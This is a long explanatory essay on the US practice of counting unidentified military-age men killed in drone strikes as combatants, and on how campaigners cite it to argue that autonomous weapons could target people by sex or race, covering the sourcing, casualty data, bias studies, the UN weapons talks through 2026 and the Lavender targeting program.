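# US drone strikes and “military-age males” as a precedent for bias in autonomous weapons

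## Did the United States count every military-age man killed by a drone as a combatant?

A drone strike is an attack from an armed aircraft whose crew controls it from a distance. The US military and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) have carried out such strikes since 2001, first in Afghanistan and later in countries where the United States was not officially at war, including Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya. *Secret ‘Kill List’ Proves a Test of Obama’s Principles and Will* (Becker and Shane, 2012), a New York Times article, reported that the government recorded men who died in these strikes as combatants unless intelligence later cleared them. Disarmament campaigners have since cited the practice as a warning about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, use sensor data to select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Whether the practice supports that warning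 depends first on what the United States actually did, and the public evidence on that is patchy.

Personality strikes target a person whose identity the attackers believe they know, usually a named militant on an approved list. In a signature strike, the attackers do not know who the targets are, and fire because the targets' behaviour fits a pattern that analysts take to indicate militancy. Zenko, in *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2012), traces the signature strikes in Pakistan to early 2008, under George W. Bush.

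A "military-age male" is a man or older boy whom soldiers judge old enough to fight, whether or not he does. The label is much older than the drone. Colin Powell recalled it from Vietnam, where it was shortened to MAM. He described helicopter pilots who fired in front of any peasant who looked suspicious and, if he moved, treated the movement as proof of hostile intent. Zenko notes that military doctrine does not define the term. In Afghanistan, soldiers could demand a biometric scan from any male between 15 and 70, while *‘Military Age Males’ in US Drone Strikes*, from the research charity Action on Armed Violence, puts the lower limit at 16.

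The law of war has the opposite default, known as the presumption of civilian status. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. The United States never ratified the Protocol. In The Intercept's *American Drone Assassinations May Violate International Law, Experts Say* (2015), one critic accused the United States of "turning the exception into the rule" by presuming that the people it had killed were taking part in hostilities.

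### The 2012 report and the replies to it

Becker and Shane interviewed three dozen current and former advisers to President Obama. Citing several administration officials, they wrote that he had embraced a disputed way of counting civilian casualties that "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants", unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. The words "in effect" matter because the reporters quoted no written order. They also described the method as the CIA's, which the president accepted. Woods (2012), writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom that keeps its own tally of strikes, at first attributed the redefinition to Obama. The Bureau then published a correction saying it now understood that the policy had begun under Bush.

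Counterterrorism officials defended the counting rule as simple logic, saying that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a top Qaeda operative, were probably up to no good. One official said that innocent neighbours do not hitch rides in a truck heading for the border with guns and bombs in the back. That reasoning seems fair for the truck, but a "strike zone" can also be a house or a stretch of village, where people can be near a militant without choosing to be.

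Other officials complained to the White House about the rule. One called it "guilt by association" and objected to the assumption that a group of seven men must all be militants, when the people counting the corpses were not really sure who they were. Three former senior intelligence officials told Becker and Shane that they could not believe the administration's totals. A senior official had put civilian deaths in Pakistan under Obama in the single digits, and John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, had claimed in 2011 that a year of strikes had killed no noncombatants.

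On the day the article appeared, the White House neither confirmed nor denied the rule. Its spokesman, Jay Carney, stressed the president's wish to avoid civilian casualties and declined to discuss how officials reached their decisions, according to *White House Responds to Report on Obama's Role in Targeted Killings* (Robinson, 2012). An unnamed aide quoted in Fox News' *Obama aides defend claim* (2012) called the story "a wild oversimplification that lacks context". A week after the article, an official came closer to confirming the rule, telling ProPublica's *Dissecting Obama's Standard on Drone Strike Deaths* that the report was "not wrong" about one kind of case. The official said that if the government knows a house is being used to make bombs or plan an attack, it assumes that every man of fighting age inside is involved. This is much narrower than counting every such man in a strike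 zone, but it uses the same reasoning, inferring guilt from presence and sex.

The White House first formally answered this question in May 2013, in a footnote to its *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force*. The document required near certainty that no non-combatant would be harmed before any strike outside "areas of active hostilities". In the footnote, the White House defined "non-combatant", said that military-age males may be non-combatants, and denied that the government deemed "all military-aged males in the vicinity of a target" to be combatants.

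That denial is narrower than it seems. "Not all" would still allow officials to treat nearly all military-age men as combatants, or every such man in certain kinds of place. The document did not name the areas of active hostilities where its standards did not apply. It also tied the footnote to a test that officials apply before a strike, so readers could not tell whether the same definition governed the count afterwards, a gap that the campaign paper *Sex and Drone Strikes* pointed out in 2014. The document did not describe the CIA's practice up to then either. The new standards also came in slowly. Common Dreams' *Boy's Death in Drone Strike Tests Obama's Transparency Pledge* (2013) reported that the CIA could keep firing in Pakistan under the old rules at least until the end of that year.

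The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, closed part of the gap three years later. ODNI's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) repeated the footnote beside a table of deaths. It added that the non-combatant figures included people whom the government had an "insufficient basis" for assessing as combatants. Taken literally, this reverses the counting rule. ODNI's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) repeated the wording about military-age males.

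The Intercept's *Obama Administration Finally Releases Its Dubious Drone Death Toll* (2016), however, reported that former military and intelligence officials had that week confirmed to the Los Angeles Times that counting military-age men as combatants by default had been a practice under Obama "until recently". The Intercept's own source, a member of the intelligence community who had worked on targeted-killing missions and leaked documents about the Pentagon's drone operations, said the military labelled a dead man an enemy killed in action unless there was evidence that he was not of military age or not an unlawful combatant.

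The default was probably real and officials dropped it some time before the middle of 2016, which would reconcile these accounts. The United States does not seem to have counted every man killed as a combatant everywhere. But for some years the CIA, and apparently the military too, counted a man who died near people they suspected as a combatant unless evidence showed otherwise.

### Counting the dead is not the same as choosing them

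Becker and Shane's 2012 article described how officials classified people who were already dead, but readers quickly took it to be about who could be targeted. Gabor Rona of Human Rights First told ProPublica within days that he had never before heard that being in a certain place at a certain age could make a person "targetable". Zenko introduced the same sentence from the Times as the methodology of signature strikes, and AOAV later called it the metric for deciding who is a legitimate target. *Sex and Drone Strikes* more carefully separates the use of maleness in a targeting signature, in the estimate of harm to bystanders before a strike, and in the count of bodies afterward.

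The evidence for this counting rule is fairly strong. Officials described it to different newsrooms over four years, there was one partial admission, and those who denied it objected only to the word "all". However, nearly everyone who described the rule did so anonymously, which weakens the evidence.

The evidence on bystanders is more explicit, but it comes from a single New York Times report, which Gulf News republished as *Trump's secret rules for drone strikes outside war zones disclosed*. According to the report, officials who reviewed the first Trump administration's strike rules in 2021 found that the principles for certain countries often required "near certainty" that women and children would not die but only "reasonable certainty" for civilian men. ACLU's *Trump’s Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents’ Unchecked License to Kill* repeats the Times's account and does not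 independently confirm it. The unredacted parts of the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) include the near-certainty standard and a clause that permits "variations", but nothing about men. If the officials described the country rules correctly, those rules differ from the counting rule because they treat the men as civilians but accept a higher risk of killing them.

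An older case shows the same attitude without any written rule. In November 2002 a CIA drone followed the Qaeda planner Abu Ali al-Harithi in Yemen as his party left a compound in two vehicles, the men in one and the women in the other. Zenko quotes an official as saying afterwards, "If the women hadn't gotten into another car, we wouldn't have fired." The missile killed al-Harithi and five other men, one of them a US citizen whose presence the CIA had not known about. Zenko classes this as a signature strike, but that seems wrong because an analyst had recognised al-Harithi's voice on a satellite phone before the drone fired. The sex of al-Harithi's companions affected the decision to fire, although the CIA had not targeted him because he was a man.

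The record on targeting itself is thin. Zenko cites the journalist Daniel Klaidman, who reports that Obama learned about signature strikes when the CIA's deputy director told him the agency could see many "military-age males" on the ground with links to terrorism, but could not always say who they were. That description combines being male with behaviour. State Department officials complained to the White House that the criteria were too lax, and one joked that the CIA took "three guys doing jumping jacks" for a training camp. Men loading fertiliser onto a truck might be bombmakers or farmers. The government has kept its signatures secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether being male was a formal criterion, an unspoken assumption, or just a trait of most of the people who matched.

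The sex of the dead does not settle the question either. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism has collected the names of 732 people whom CIA drones reportedly killed in Pakistan between 2004 and 2016. AOAV counts 607 men, 3 women and 101 children among them and leaves the rest unclassified, so men make up about 85 per cent of the 711 in those groups. The list omits anyone whom no reporter or relative named, and may well miss women more often than men. More importantly, attacks on real militants, who were mostly men, would produce much the same list as attacks on men chosen because they were men.

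All of these uses assume that someone can tell a man from a woman, or from a boy, on a screen. *Embodying algorithmic war* focuses on the killing of 23 people in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, in 2010. It argues that software, images and drone crews' own emotions help produce the "military-age" body the crews see, so they are not simply reading sex and race off the picture. This is an interpretation of one attack and gives no error rate, but it suggests that an error would enter when someone judged a figure on a video feed to be an adult man, before anyone applied a counting rule. Afghanistan counted as an area of active hostilities, so the assurances of 2013 and 2016 would not have covered an attack like this one.

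### How the rule hides its own mistakes

Suppose a strike on a compound kills seven men. Intelligence analysts identify two of them as militants, and nobody knows who the other five were. Under the counting rule, the dead would be counted as seven combatants and no civilians, rather than the two combatants and five civilians counted under the presumption of civilian status.

Neither record contains any information about the five. Some may have been militants, in which case the second record overstates the civilian toll. But recording five civilian deaths gives a reason to investigate who the men were and why they fit the pattern that prompted the strike. Under the counting rule, only new intelligence about a particular dead man can correct a record of no civilian deaths, and an agency that believes all seven men were militants has little reason to look for it.

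Now the same pattern is seen at another compound, and an official wants to know how well it worked last time. The first record shows that it was right about every man, but under the second, it was confirmed right about only two in seven. If the official relies on the first, the pattern gets used again, more unidentified men die, and each is counted as another success. AOAV calls the result "an almost self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of harm to bystanders would also be too low if analysts based them on that record.

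How often later evidence breaks this loop depends on how well strikes are reviewed afterward, and reviews from the air are poor. The Intercept cites a study from Afghanistan in which the first aerial damage assessments missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where ground investigators later confirmed them. It is not publicly known whether CIA analysts tuned their signatures on these counts, but they would have needed another measure of success to avoid the problem.

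### Why the death tolls differ

ODNI estimated that 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between January 2009 and the end of 2015 killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. The Bureau counted 380 to 801 civilian deaths over the same period, using press reports, leaked documents, court papers and field investigations, according to a report republished by Transcend (2016). The low end of the Bureau's range is about six times the official low estimate, and the high end is about seven times the official high estimate.

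In the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Drone revelations raise profile of Bureau data* (2012), its reporter Chris Woods says that the narrow definition of a civilian explains "in part" the gulf between the Bureau's and the official counts of civilian deaths. AOAV goes further. It compares the Bureau's total of 2,753 dead, including militants, with an official total of 2,436, and infers that US figures had counted dozens of young male civilians as combatants. But the totals differ by 317, and the two low estimates of civilian deaths differ by 316. If the totals cover the same strikes, the two sides roughly agree at the low end on the number of combatants, and the Bureau's extra civilians are missing from the official count altogether. Relabelling civilians as combatants would not by itself produce this pattern, although subtracting one minimum from another gives only a rough result and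 the high estimates may give a different one.

Women and small children are a further difficulty, since a rule about military-age males could not have classified them as combatants. Woods writes that the Bureau named 44 civilians killed in a single US cruise-missile attack in Yemen in December 2009, and that officials had early reports of dozens of dead women and children. If the official tally includes all 44, it leaves between 20 and 72 civilian deaths for the other 472 strikes.

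The government offered other explanations. ODNI said that it had intelligence outsiders lack, such as intercepts and video from before and after a strike, and that militants plant false reports in the local press. Outside counts do have faults. Researchers at Columbia Law School examined the 2011 tallies for Pakistan and found that they share the flaws of the news stories they are based on, which often depend on anonymous Pakistani officials and use no standard definition of "militant" or "civilian". These flaws could make a count too high or too low.

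### The rules since 2017

The count has become harder to check because President Trump revoked the requirement to publish yearly strike statistics in March 2019, as AOAV notes. President Biden suspended Trump's 2017 framework when he took office and replaced it in October 2022. The White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* restored the standard of near certainty that a strike would not harm any non-combatants, though it allowed variances. It also required agencies to report the number and identities of the dead within days.

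Trump rescinded that memorandum on 30 January 2025 and restored the 2017 framework, which the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) confirms is the policy in force. The following month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that loosened limits on commanders and widened the range of people they may target, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. The 2017 text calls for a description of collateral damage after an operation, but its public passages contain no rule for classifying the dead. The 2026 report does not mention whether the lower standard for civilian men returned with the framework.

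The same report covers US strikes since September 2025 in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific against what it calls violent drug trafficking organizations. It does not include a death toll or how the military classified the people it killed. It justifies the strikes as self-defence, which may affect the count more than any rule about men. The 2013 footnote that gave the assurance about military-age males also excluded from "non-combatant" anyone "targetable in the exercise of national self-defense". If officials still use that definition, then when they decide they may attack the people on a boat, they also remove those people from the civilian count, whatever their age or sex.

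## How did campaigners turn the practice into an argument about autonomous weapons?

The idea that drone strikes set a precedent for autonomous weapons comes mostly from a few disarmament campaigners. Ray Acheson writes for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a feminist peace organisation. Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash worked at Article 36, a London group named after the treaty article on reviewing the legality of new weapons. Acheson and Moyes have also campaigned with Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. In October 2014, Acheson, Moyes and Nash published *Sex and Drone Strikes*, which already contains most of the argument.

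### The 2014 paper

Most of the paper is about drones, and it hedges its claims about US conduct. It refers to an "apparent practice" and "some indications" that the United States used maleness as a sign of militancy, but it omits the qualifier "in effect" when quoting the New York Times on the counting rule.

The campaigners' main objection is that an attacker may not use a trait people cannot control to decide whom to kill, because doing so strips a whole section of society of its protection. They allow that men in a given area may be more likely than women to be militants, or even that most men there may be militants, but argue that this does not justify targeting by sex. They reject conscription as a justification for the same reason, since a state that drafts only men is already sorting people by sex.

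The legal argument starts from the presumption that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. The authors reject the objection that being male removes this doubt, because accepting it would tie being male more closely to being a militant than to simply being a person. They add that choosing targets by sex is direct discrimination under human rights law.

The campaigners list five ways a drone strike can kill civilians without deliberately targeting them as civilians, and think assumptions about men matter in three. A signature strike may hit a man partly because his sex fits the pattern used to choose targets. Analysts may mistake a male bystander for a militant and so not count his presence as a reason against the strike. Or they may recognise him as a civilian and accept his death as collateral damage. The rule for counting casualties applies only after the strike, when it hides such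 mistakes from the people planning the next one.

Acheson, Moyes and Nash worried that the practice would set a precedent for other governments as well as for machines. In February 2014 the Syrian government reportedly agreed to let "innocent civilians" leave the besieged city of Homs, and singled out women, children, the wounded and the elderly. This wording suggested that it might treat the remaining men as combatants. Samantha Power, the US ambassador to the United Nations, voiced concern about what would happen to people who fell into the government's hands. Acheson, Moyes and Nash thought the United States was right to object to the wording, but that its own drone policy weakened its moral authority to do so.

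The paper ends with a short warning about autonomous weapons. It argues that signature strikes "could presage the emergence of decision-making by computers", a claim taken from an Article 36 piece of June 2012, published three weeks after the Times report. The paper links the two through proxies, measurable features that stand in for something a sensor cannot measure. Some weapons already recognise targets by a heat shape or a radar signature, and governments disclose little about how often civilian objects share those features. Using a person's sex to identify him as a militant, whether in a bureaucratic procedure or in a machine, sets "a dangerous precedent", the paper argues. People could end up only authorising the process, and someone could die without any other human being knowing why.

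The argument about autonomous weapons was still a side issue in 2014. The paper's four recommendations include ending signature strikes and ending the use of sex as a sign of militancy, but none mentions autonomous weapons.

### Why they call it gender-based violence

Acheson, Moyes and Nash define gender-based violence as violence against a person based on their sex or gender. They say women and girls suffer most of it, but men can be victims too. In drone strikes, the attackers want to kill militants, and sex serves as "one proxy for another identity". The violence counts as gendered because the attackers use sex to help decide whom to kill. Acheson, Moyes and Nash do not claim that drone crews hate men. They compare the practice with racial profiling. A police officer who stops black drivers because he expects to find drugs need not dislike black people.

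This definition covers targeting signatures that include being male, and cases where analysts take a bystander for a militant because he is a man. It fits the strike rules reported from the first Trump administration less well. Those rules accepted a higher risk of killing civilian men than of killing women, but they treated the men as civilians, so they did not use maleness as evidence of militancy. The paper's broader argument about stereotypes fits that case better: seeing men as natural fighters makes their lives seem expendable, while seeing women as weak helps to keep them out of political power. A reader could reject the label "gender-based violence" and still accept the moral objection, which rests only on the premise that nobody chooses their sex.

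### From "could" to "will"

In August 2019 Moyes made explicit a step that the 2014 paper had only implied. He asked why, if men can be classed as combatants after they are killed, they could not be classed as targets beforehand. The question matters because the evidence about how the dead were counted is much better than the evidence about how the CIA chose its targets. Moyes's question suggests how counting men as combatants might lead to targeting them, but it is not evidence that this happened.

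Acheson, who also wrote the chapter "Gender and Bias" for Stop Killer Robots, published two papers on autonomous weapons in October 2020. Acheson (2020), in *New publications provide feminist perspectives on autonomous weapon systems*, summarises both. *Autonomous weapons and patriarchy* is about weapons that algorithms direct against people who are "racialised, gendered, and otherwise categorised", and it concludes that their use will violate human rights and dignity. In 2014 the authors had written only that the precedent "may have problematic implications". *Autonomous weapons and gender-based violence* covers sexual violence and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for what such a weapon does. Acheson connects that difficulty to the impunity that people who commit gendered violence already have.

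Campaigners also came to describe the drone practice in stronger terms. By 2024 WILPF was describing policies that count all cisgendered men (men whose gender identity matches their sex at birth) as militants. This overstates the record, because the reported rule applied only to men of fighting age in a strike zone, and by 2016 the US government had twice said officially that such men could be non-combatants. The accounts of the rule also contain nothing about gender identity.

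### The argument step by step

Put together from these texts, the argument runs as follows.

1. US officials took maleness, together with age and location, as evidence that a person was a combatant.
2. Being male does not make anyone a combatant, so this inference takes protection away from civilian men.
3. Officials who accept the inference about the dead have little reason to reject it when they choose targets.
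4. A sensor cannot detect whether someone is a combatant, so an autonomous weapon that attacks people has to rely on features it can measure.
5. The people who design and use the weapon will choose those features, and the data behind them, according to what their armed forces already assume.
6. Such a weapon is therefore likely to attack some men because they are men, and nobody will review that judgement before it fires.

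The campaigners' prediction that armed forces will carry their assumptions over into software is the part of their argument that is hardest to support from the drone record. The heat shapes and radar signatures in the 2014 paper identify objects, and the paper gives no example of a weapon that could recognise a man.

Campaigners cite the practice to support three claims about bias. The first is that a state could deliberately program a weapon to attack men of fighting age. The second is that, without anyone writing such a rule, analysts who already assume that unidentified men are militants would pass on that assumption when they label the software's training examples. The third is that a system could be biased by accident, for example by recognising some groups badly because its training data contained few of them.

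The counting rule is good evidence that a military or intelligence agency can assume for years that military-age men are combatants. It is weaker evidence that a state would program a weapon to use sex as a targeting criterion, since the US criteria for signature strikes are still secret. It has almost no bearing on accidental errors in data, because officials applied the rule knowingly.

The claim about race needs its own evidence. Hayley Ramsay-Jones wrote about racism and autonomous weapons for the campaign in 2020, and Stop Killer Robots has a web page on how these weapons "could reinforce racial bias and discrimination". In the 2014 paper, though, race appeared only in the comparison with police profiling. None of the officials who described the counting rule said it mentioned race. Race might still have influenced where the United States was willing to apply such a rule, since most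 of the men it covered were in countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. But the same pattern would appear if the government had chosen where to carry out strikes based only on where it believed al-Qaeda was.

### What the campaigners want

Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed to target people, along with any that their users cannot meaningfully control. A ban on targeting people would deal with all three kinds of bias, because a weapon that may attack only objects such as tanks and missiles needs no definition of a male combatant. The ban would not affect drone crews who themselves assume that military-age males are combatants, or decision-support systems, which recommend targets but leave people to decide whether to attack. WILPF rejects all military uses of artificial intelligence, which would include decision-support systems.

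### What governments did with the argument

Governments have taken up the word "bias" and left out sex and race. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty restricting particular kinds of weapon. In 2023 its members told a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That mandate left open whether the result would be binding. InterAgency Institute's *Human control, bias and risk* (2025), which Stop Killer Robots funded, identified bias, human control and risk as among the deadlocks in the 2024 sessions.

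GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) that the group's Dutch chair circulated in December 2025, has two lines on bias. Under the draft, states "should" do what they can to avoid or reduce "unintended bias", including in data sets, and automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too readily. The draft does not mention sex, gender or race.

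The word "unintended" leaves out much of what worried Acheson, Moyes and Nash, because an official who tells a weapon to attack men of fighting age does so on purpose. The draft also prohibits attacks on civilians, but an official who sincerely believes every man in a strike zone is a combatant will not think he is attacking civilians. Counterterrorism officials defended the counting rule in 2012 with much the same reasoning. The draft therefore deals most directly with accidental bias, where the drone precedent is least useful.

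Another line in the draft comes closer to what the campaigners want. It includes restricting the weapons' use "to military objects" among the ways to keep them under human judgement and control. Taken literally, that would rule out attacks on people, but it too is only something states "should" do.

Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that some observers tried to strengthen the draft in January 2026 by asking for a closer link between algorithmic bias and the law of war, especially the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Some also wanted an explicit ban on weapons that target people. In March, Stop Killer Robots called in *Box IV* (2026) for the part of the draft containing the lines on bias to become legally binding. More of the argument that month was about human control. Varella (2026) writes in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the United States rejected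 the term and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

The experts held their last session from 31 August to 4 September. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one meeting, shows broad support for keeping the bias paragraphs. Ukraine wanted to replace "should" with "must", arguing that reducing bias is one of the precautions the law already requires in an attack. Mexico wanted tests in conditions as unpredictable as real combat, partly because of algorithmic bias. Peru, backed by Panama, preferred "to the extent feasible" over "as much as possible".

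A revised draft then used the words "as feasible". Britain, Switzerland, Belgium and Norway objected in the debate that followed, according to the United Nations transcript. Switzerland feared that the phrase would give states too much flexibility. Norway thought it unnecessary, since "should" already made the paragraph an encouragement rather than an obligation. The United States disliked both phrases and proposed removing the qualifier altogether. Britain agreed, and the chair did so. The change made the sentence stronger on paper, but it still said "should".

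The United States also wanted the text to state that these measures were meant to ensure compliance with the law of war. This sounds like what the observers had requested in January to make bias a legal problem, but it could have the opposite effect by limiting the concern to bias that leads to a breach of the law. Switzerland was open to such wording but said that the measures might be useful for other purposes too. The chair left the question for later talks. None of the delegations that spoke about bias in these exchanges mentioned sex, gender or race.

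On the last day of the meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained which weapons count as autonomous under the draft. A weapon counts if commanders give it a category of target and it finds the members on its own, but not if they pick out a specific group themselves, such as one military formation. A weapon sent to find "military-age males" would therefore fall under whatever rules states eventually agree. Turkey put on record at the same meeting that the text created no new obligations and should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

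The group adopted its report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The CCW's review conference in Geneva in November had to decide whether to negotiate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, and halfway through the conference Stop Killer Robots published a count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

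The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one party can block an agreement. On 21 November they agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord, with no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law blog, urged states to return to the idea of a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

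## How could sex or race enter a weapon's definition of a target?

No sensor can detect whether someone is a militant, so an autonomous weapon needs some other description of its target. In *Target profiles*, his August 2019 paper for Article 36, Moyes divides the way such a weapon works into three steps. A sensor collects data about the surroundings, a computer or a simple mechanism analyses the data, and the weapon applies force if the result meets certain conditions. Those conditions are the target profile. A gunner who fires an artillery shell decides where and when it will land, but the user of a weapon with a target profile decides only what kind of thing it will hit, somewhere within an area and a period of time.

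A weapon's target profile can contain only what its sensor measures. In a common type of anti-personnel mine, a weight of more than 10 kg presses down a spring and sets off the explosive. The designers had enemy soldiers in mind, but the profile is "heavier than 10 kg", which also fits a farmer, a cow or a three-year-old, regardless of sex.

Moyes pictures the problem as two overlapping circles, one for the things the user wants to attack and one for the things that match the weapon's target profile. How much the mismatch matters depends on where the weapon is used. He gives the example of a weapon that detects the heat of vehicle engines. On a road that soldiers share with civilians, each additional civilian car makes the weapon less likely to hit a military vehicle.

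The bias that campaigners fear requires a more capable sensor than the spring in a mine. If a camera and its software can detect build, dress or a face, a target profile may distinguish soldiers from civilians better than a mine does, but it can also distinguish men from women or one ethnic group from another.

### Four routes into the profile

Most directly, someone could write "adult male" into the target profile. A camera does not measure sex or age, so in practice a classifier would apply the category using what it had learned from pictures that people had labelled as men. Moyes thought it "not implausible" that some would defend such markers in certain settings. An explicit category is at least visible to anyone who reads the specification.

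A target profile that leaves out sex can still select men through features that correlate with it. Height, shoulder width, gait and clothing all differ on average between men and women. Location can also be a proxy. If men do the herding and guard duty in a valley, a weapon that attacks anyone outdoors there at night will mostly attack men. Dress and location can stand in for ethnicity or religion too. Moyes doubts that any marker of being a combatant would be reliable, because people take up that role and drop it again. He quotes the legal scholar Maya Brehm, who writes that sorting people by correlations "always entails a certain error rate".

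Sex or race could also enter less visibly, through the labels people give to the examples in which machine-learning software finds patterns. Suppose developers train a system on video of past strikes and take the labels from casualty records kept under the counting rule. The software would treat the unidentified men in those records as confirmed militants, and learn to classify men who look and move like them as militants too. If the developers tested the system against other records from the same archive, it would score well despite the mistake, because those records contain the same error. There is no public evidence that any military has trained a targeting system on the US strike records.

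Chandler (2021), in *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), points out that a data set can match the population exactly and still reproduce its inequalities. If nearly all the militants in a region are men, software trained on accurate records will learn to associate men with militancy. Chandler warns that, given the existing norms of war, algorithms might be less likely to recognise civilian men as non-combatants.

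Finally, software may work worse for some groups by accident. This can be hard to spot because a commander may be unable to tell which features trigger a learned profile. The practical way to detect it is to run the software on different groups and compare the errors.

### What the tests have measured

In the best-known comparison, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had three commercial face-analysis programs classify the sex of 1,270 members of parliament from photographs. The members came from three African and three European countries. The worst program misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Those programs are now long out of date, so the study shows how large such a gap can be but doesn't measure today's gap.

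Software for self-driving cars is a closer comparison, since it has to find whole people in a street scene. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images in which they had labelled people by sex, age and skin tone. The detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and at night there was a significant gap in miss rates between the sexes.

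Whether such an error kills someone depends on how the weapon uses the result. If the target profile is "adult male", a woman the software mistakes for a man becomes a target, and a man it mistakes for a woman is spared. *Gender Shades* found most errors among darker-skinned women, so a weapon that had the same flaw and targeted only men would put them at more risk than other women.

Software may also fail to detect a person at all. In a factsheet for UNIDIR, Mohan and Cho warn that biased systems may mistake civilian men for combatants and women for non-human objects. Going undetected would protect a woman from a weapon that attacks every person it detects, but it could get her killed if the software is meant to count bystanders or hold fire when civilians are near. Women of colour might be the most exposed if the gap found in face software also appeared in software that detects people,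 though neither study tested that.

Moyes argues more broadly that weapons that hold fire when they recognise a civilian undermine the presumption of civilian status, because they protect only people who match their profile of a civilian. If such a weapon failed to recognise civilians of one sex or race more often than others, those civilians would have less protection.

The view from a drone differs from the images in both the face study and the street study. Faces are rarely clear from that height, and a thermal camera records heat rather than skin colour, so the gaps could shrink, grow or change direction. No public test appears to report how often an autonomous weapon, or the recognition software inside one, misjudges people by sex or skin tone. Chandler noted in 2021 that evidence of bias was easy to find for civilian AI but scarcer for military systems, a point repeated in the later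 UNIDIR factsheet. The claim that a weapon would make such errors is therefore an inference from civilian products.

### A village of 1,000 people

Even a weapon that recognised every man and woman correctly could treat men unfairly. In a hypothetical village of 1,000 people, 300 are military-age men. Twenty of those men are militants, and everyone else is a civilian. A profile based only on sex and age would flag all 300 men, including 280 civilians.

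Suppose a sensor can detect a behaviour, such as carrying a long object after dark, that 90 per cent of militants and 10 per cent of civilians show. This cue flags 18 militants and 98 civilians. Of those civilians, 28 are military-age men and 70 are women, children and older men. Although the cue classifies nine people in ten correctly, it flags more than five civilians for every militant because the village has 49 times as many civilians as militants.

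If the profile requires both the behaviour and a military-age man, the 70 drop out and the 28 remain. The civilians still at risk are all men, but no man is worse off than before, because a civilian man's chance of matching the behaviour cue is still one in ten.

More civilians are flagged if being male also lowers the standard of evidence. Suppose an official thinks the men are suspicious anyway and loosens the cue for them, so that any long object at any hour counts. If the looser cue catches 40 per cent of civilian men, the profile flags 112 civilians, all of them men. The stricter cue had already caught 18 of the 20 militants, so the looser one can add at most two, but it would flag 84 more civilians.

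| Profile | Militants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians per militant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and age alone | 20 | 280 | 14 |
| Behaviour alone | 18 | 98 | 5.4 |
| Behaviour, military-age men only | 18 | 28 | 1.6 |
| Looser behaviour cue, military-age men only | at most 20 | 112 | at least 5.6 |

The harm to men in this example comes from accepting weaker evidence against them. This could happen even if nobody wrote a lower standard into the profile. If training labels record unidentified men as combatants, the software could learn to classify a figure as a combatant on less evidence when the figure looks like a man.

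### Lavender

The closest real case is Lavender, a program that the Israeli military reportedly used to find suspected militants in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Abraham (2024) revealed the program in *‘Lavender’*, published on 3 April by the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that they had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

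According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for them in the rest of the population. A book by the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 describes a similar system. Its examples of incriminating features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses, which people in a war zone may do for ordinary reasons.

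Lavender is a decision-support system and does not attack anyone itself. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their study of Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) place it before the systems that schedule the strikes. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) likewise classes it as software that recommends targets. In Moyes's terms, people still decided where and when each bomb would fall.

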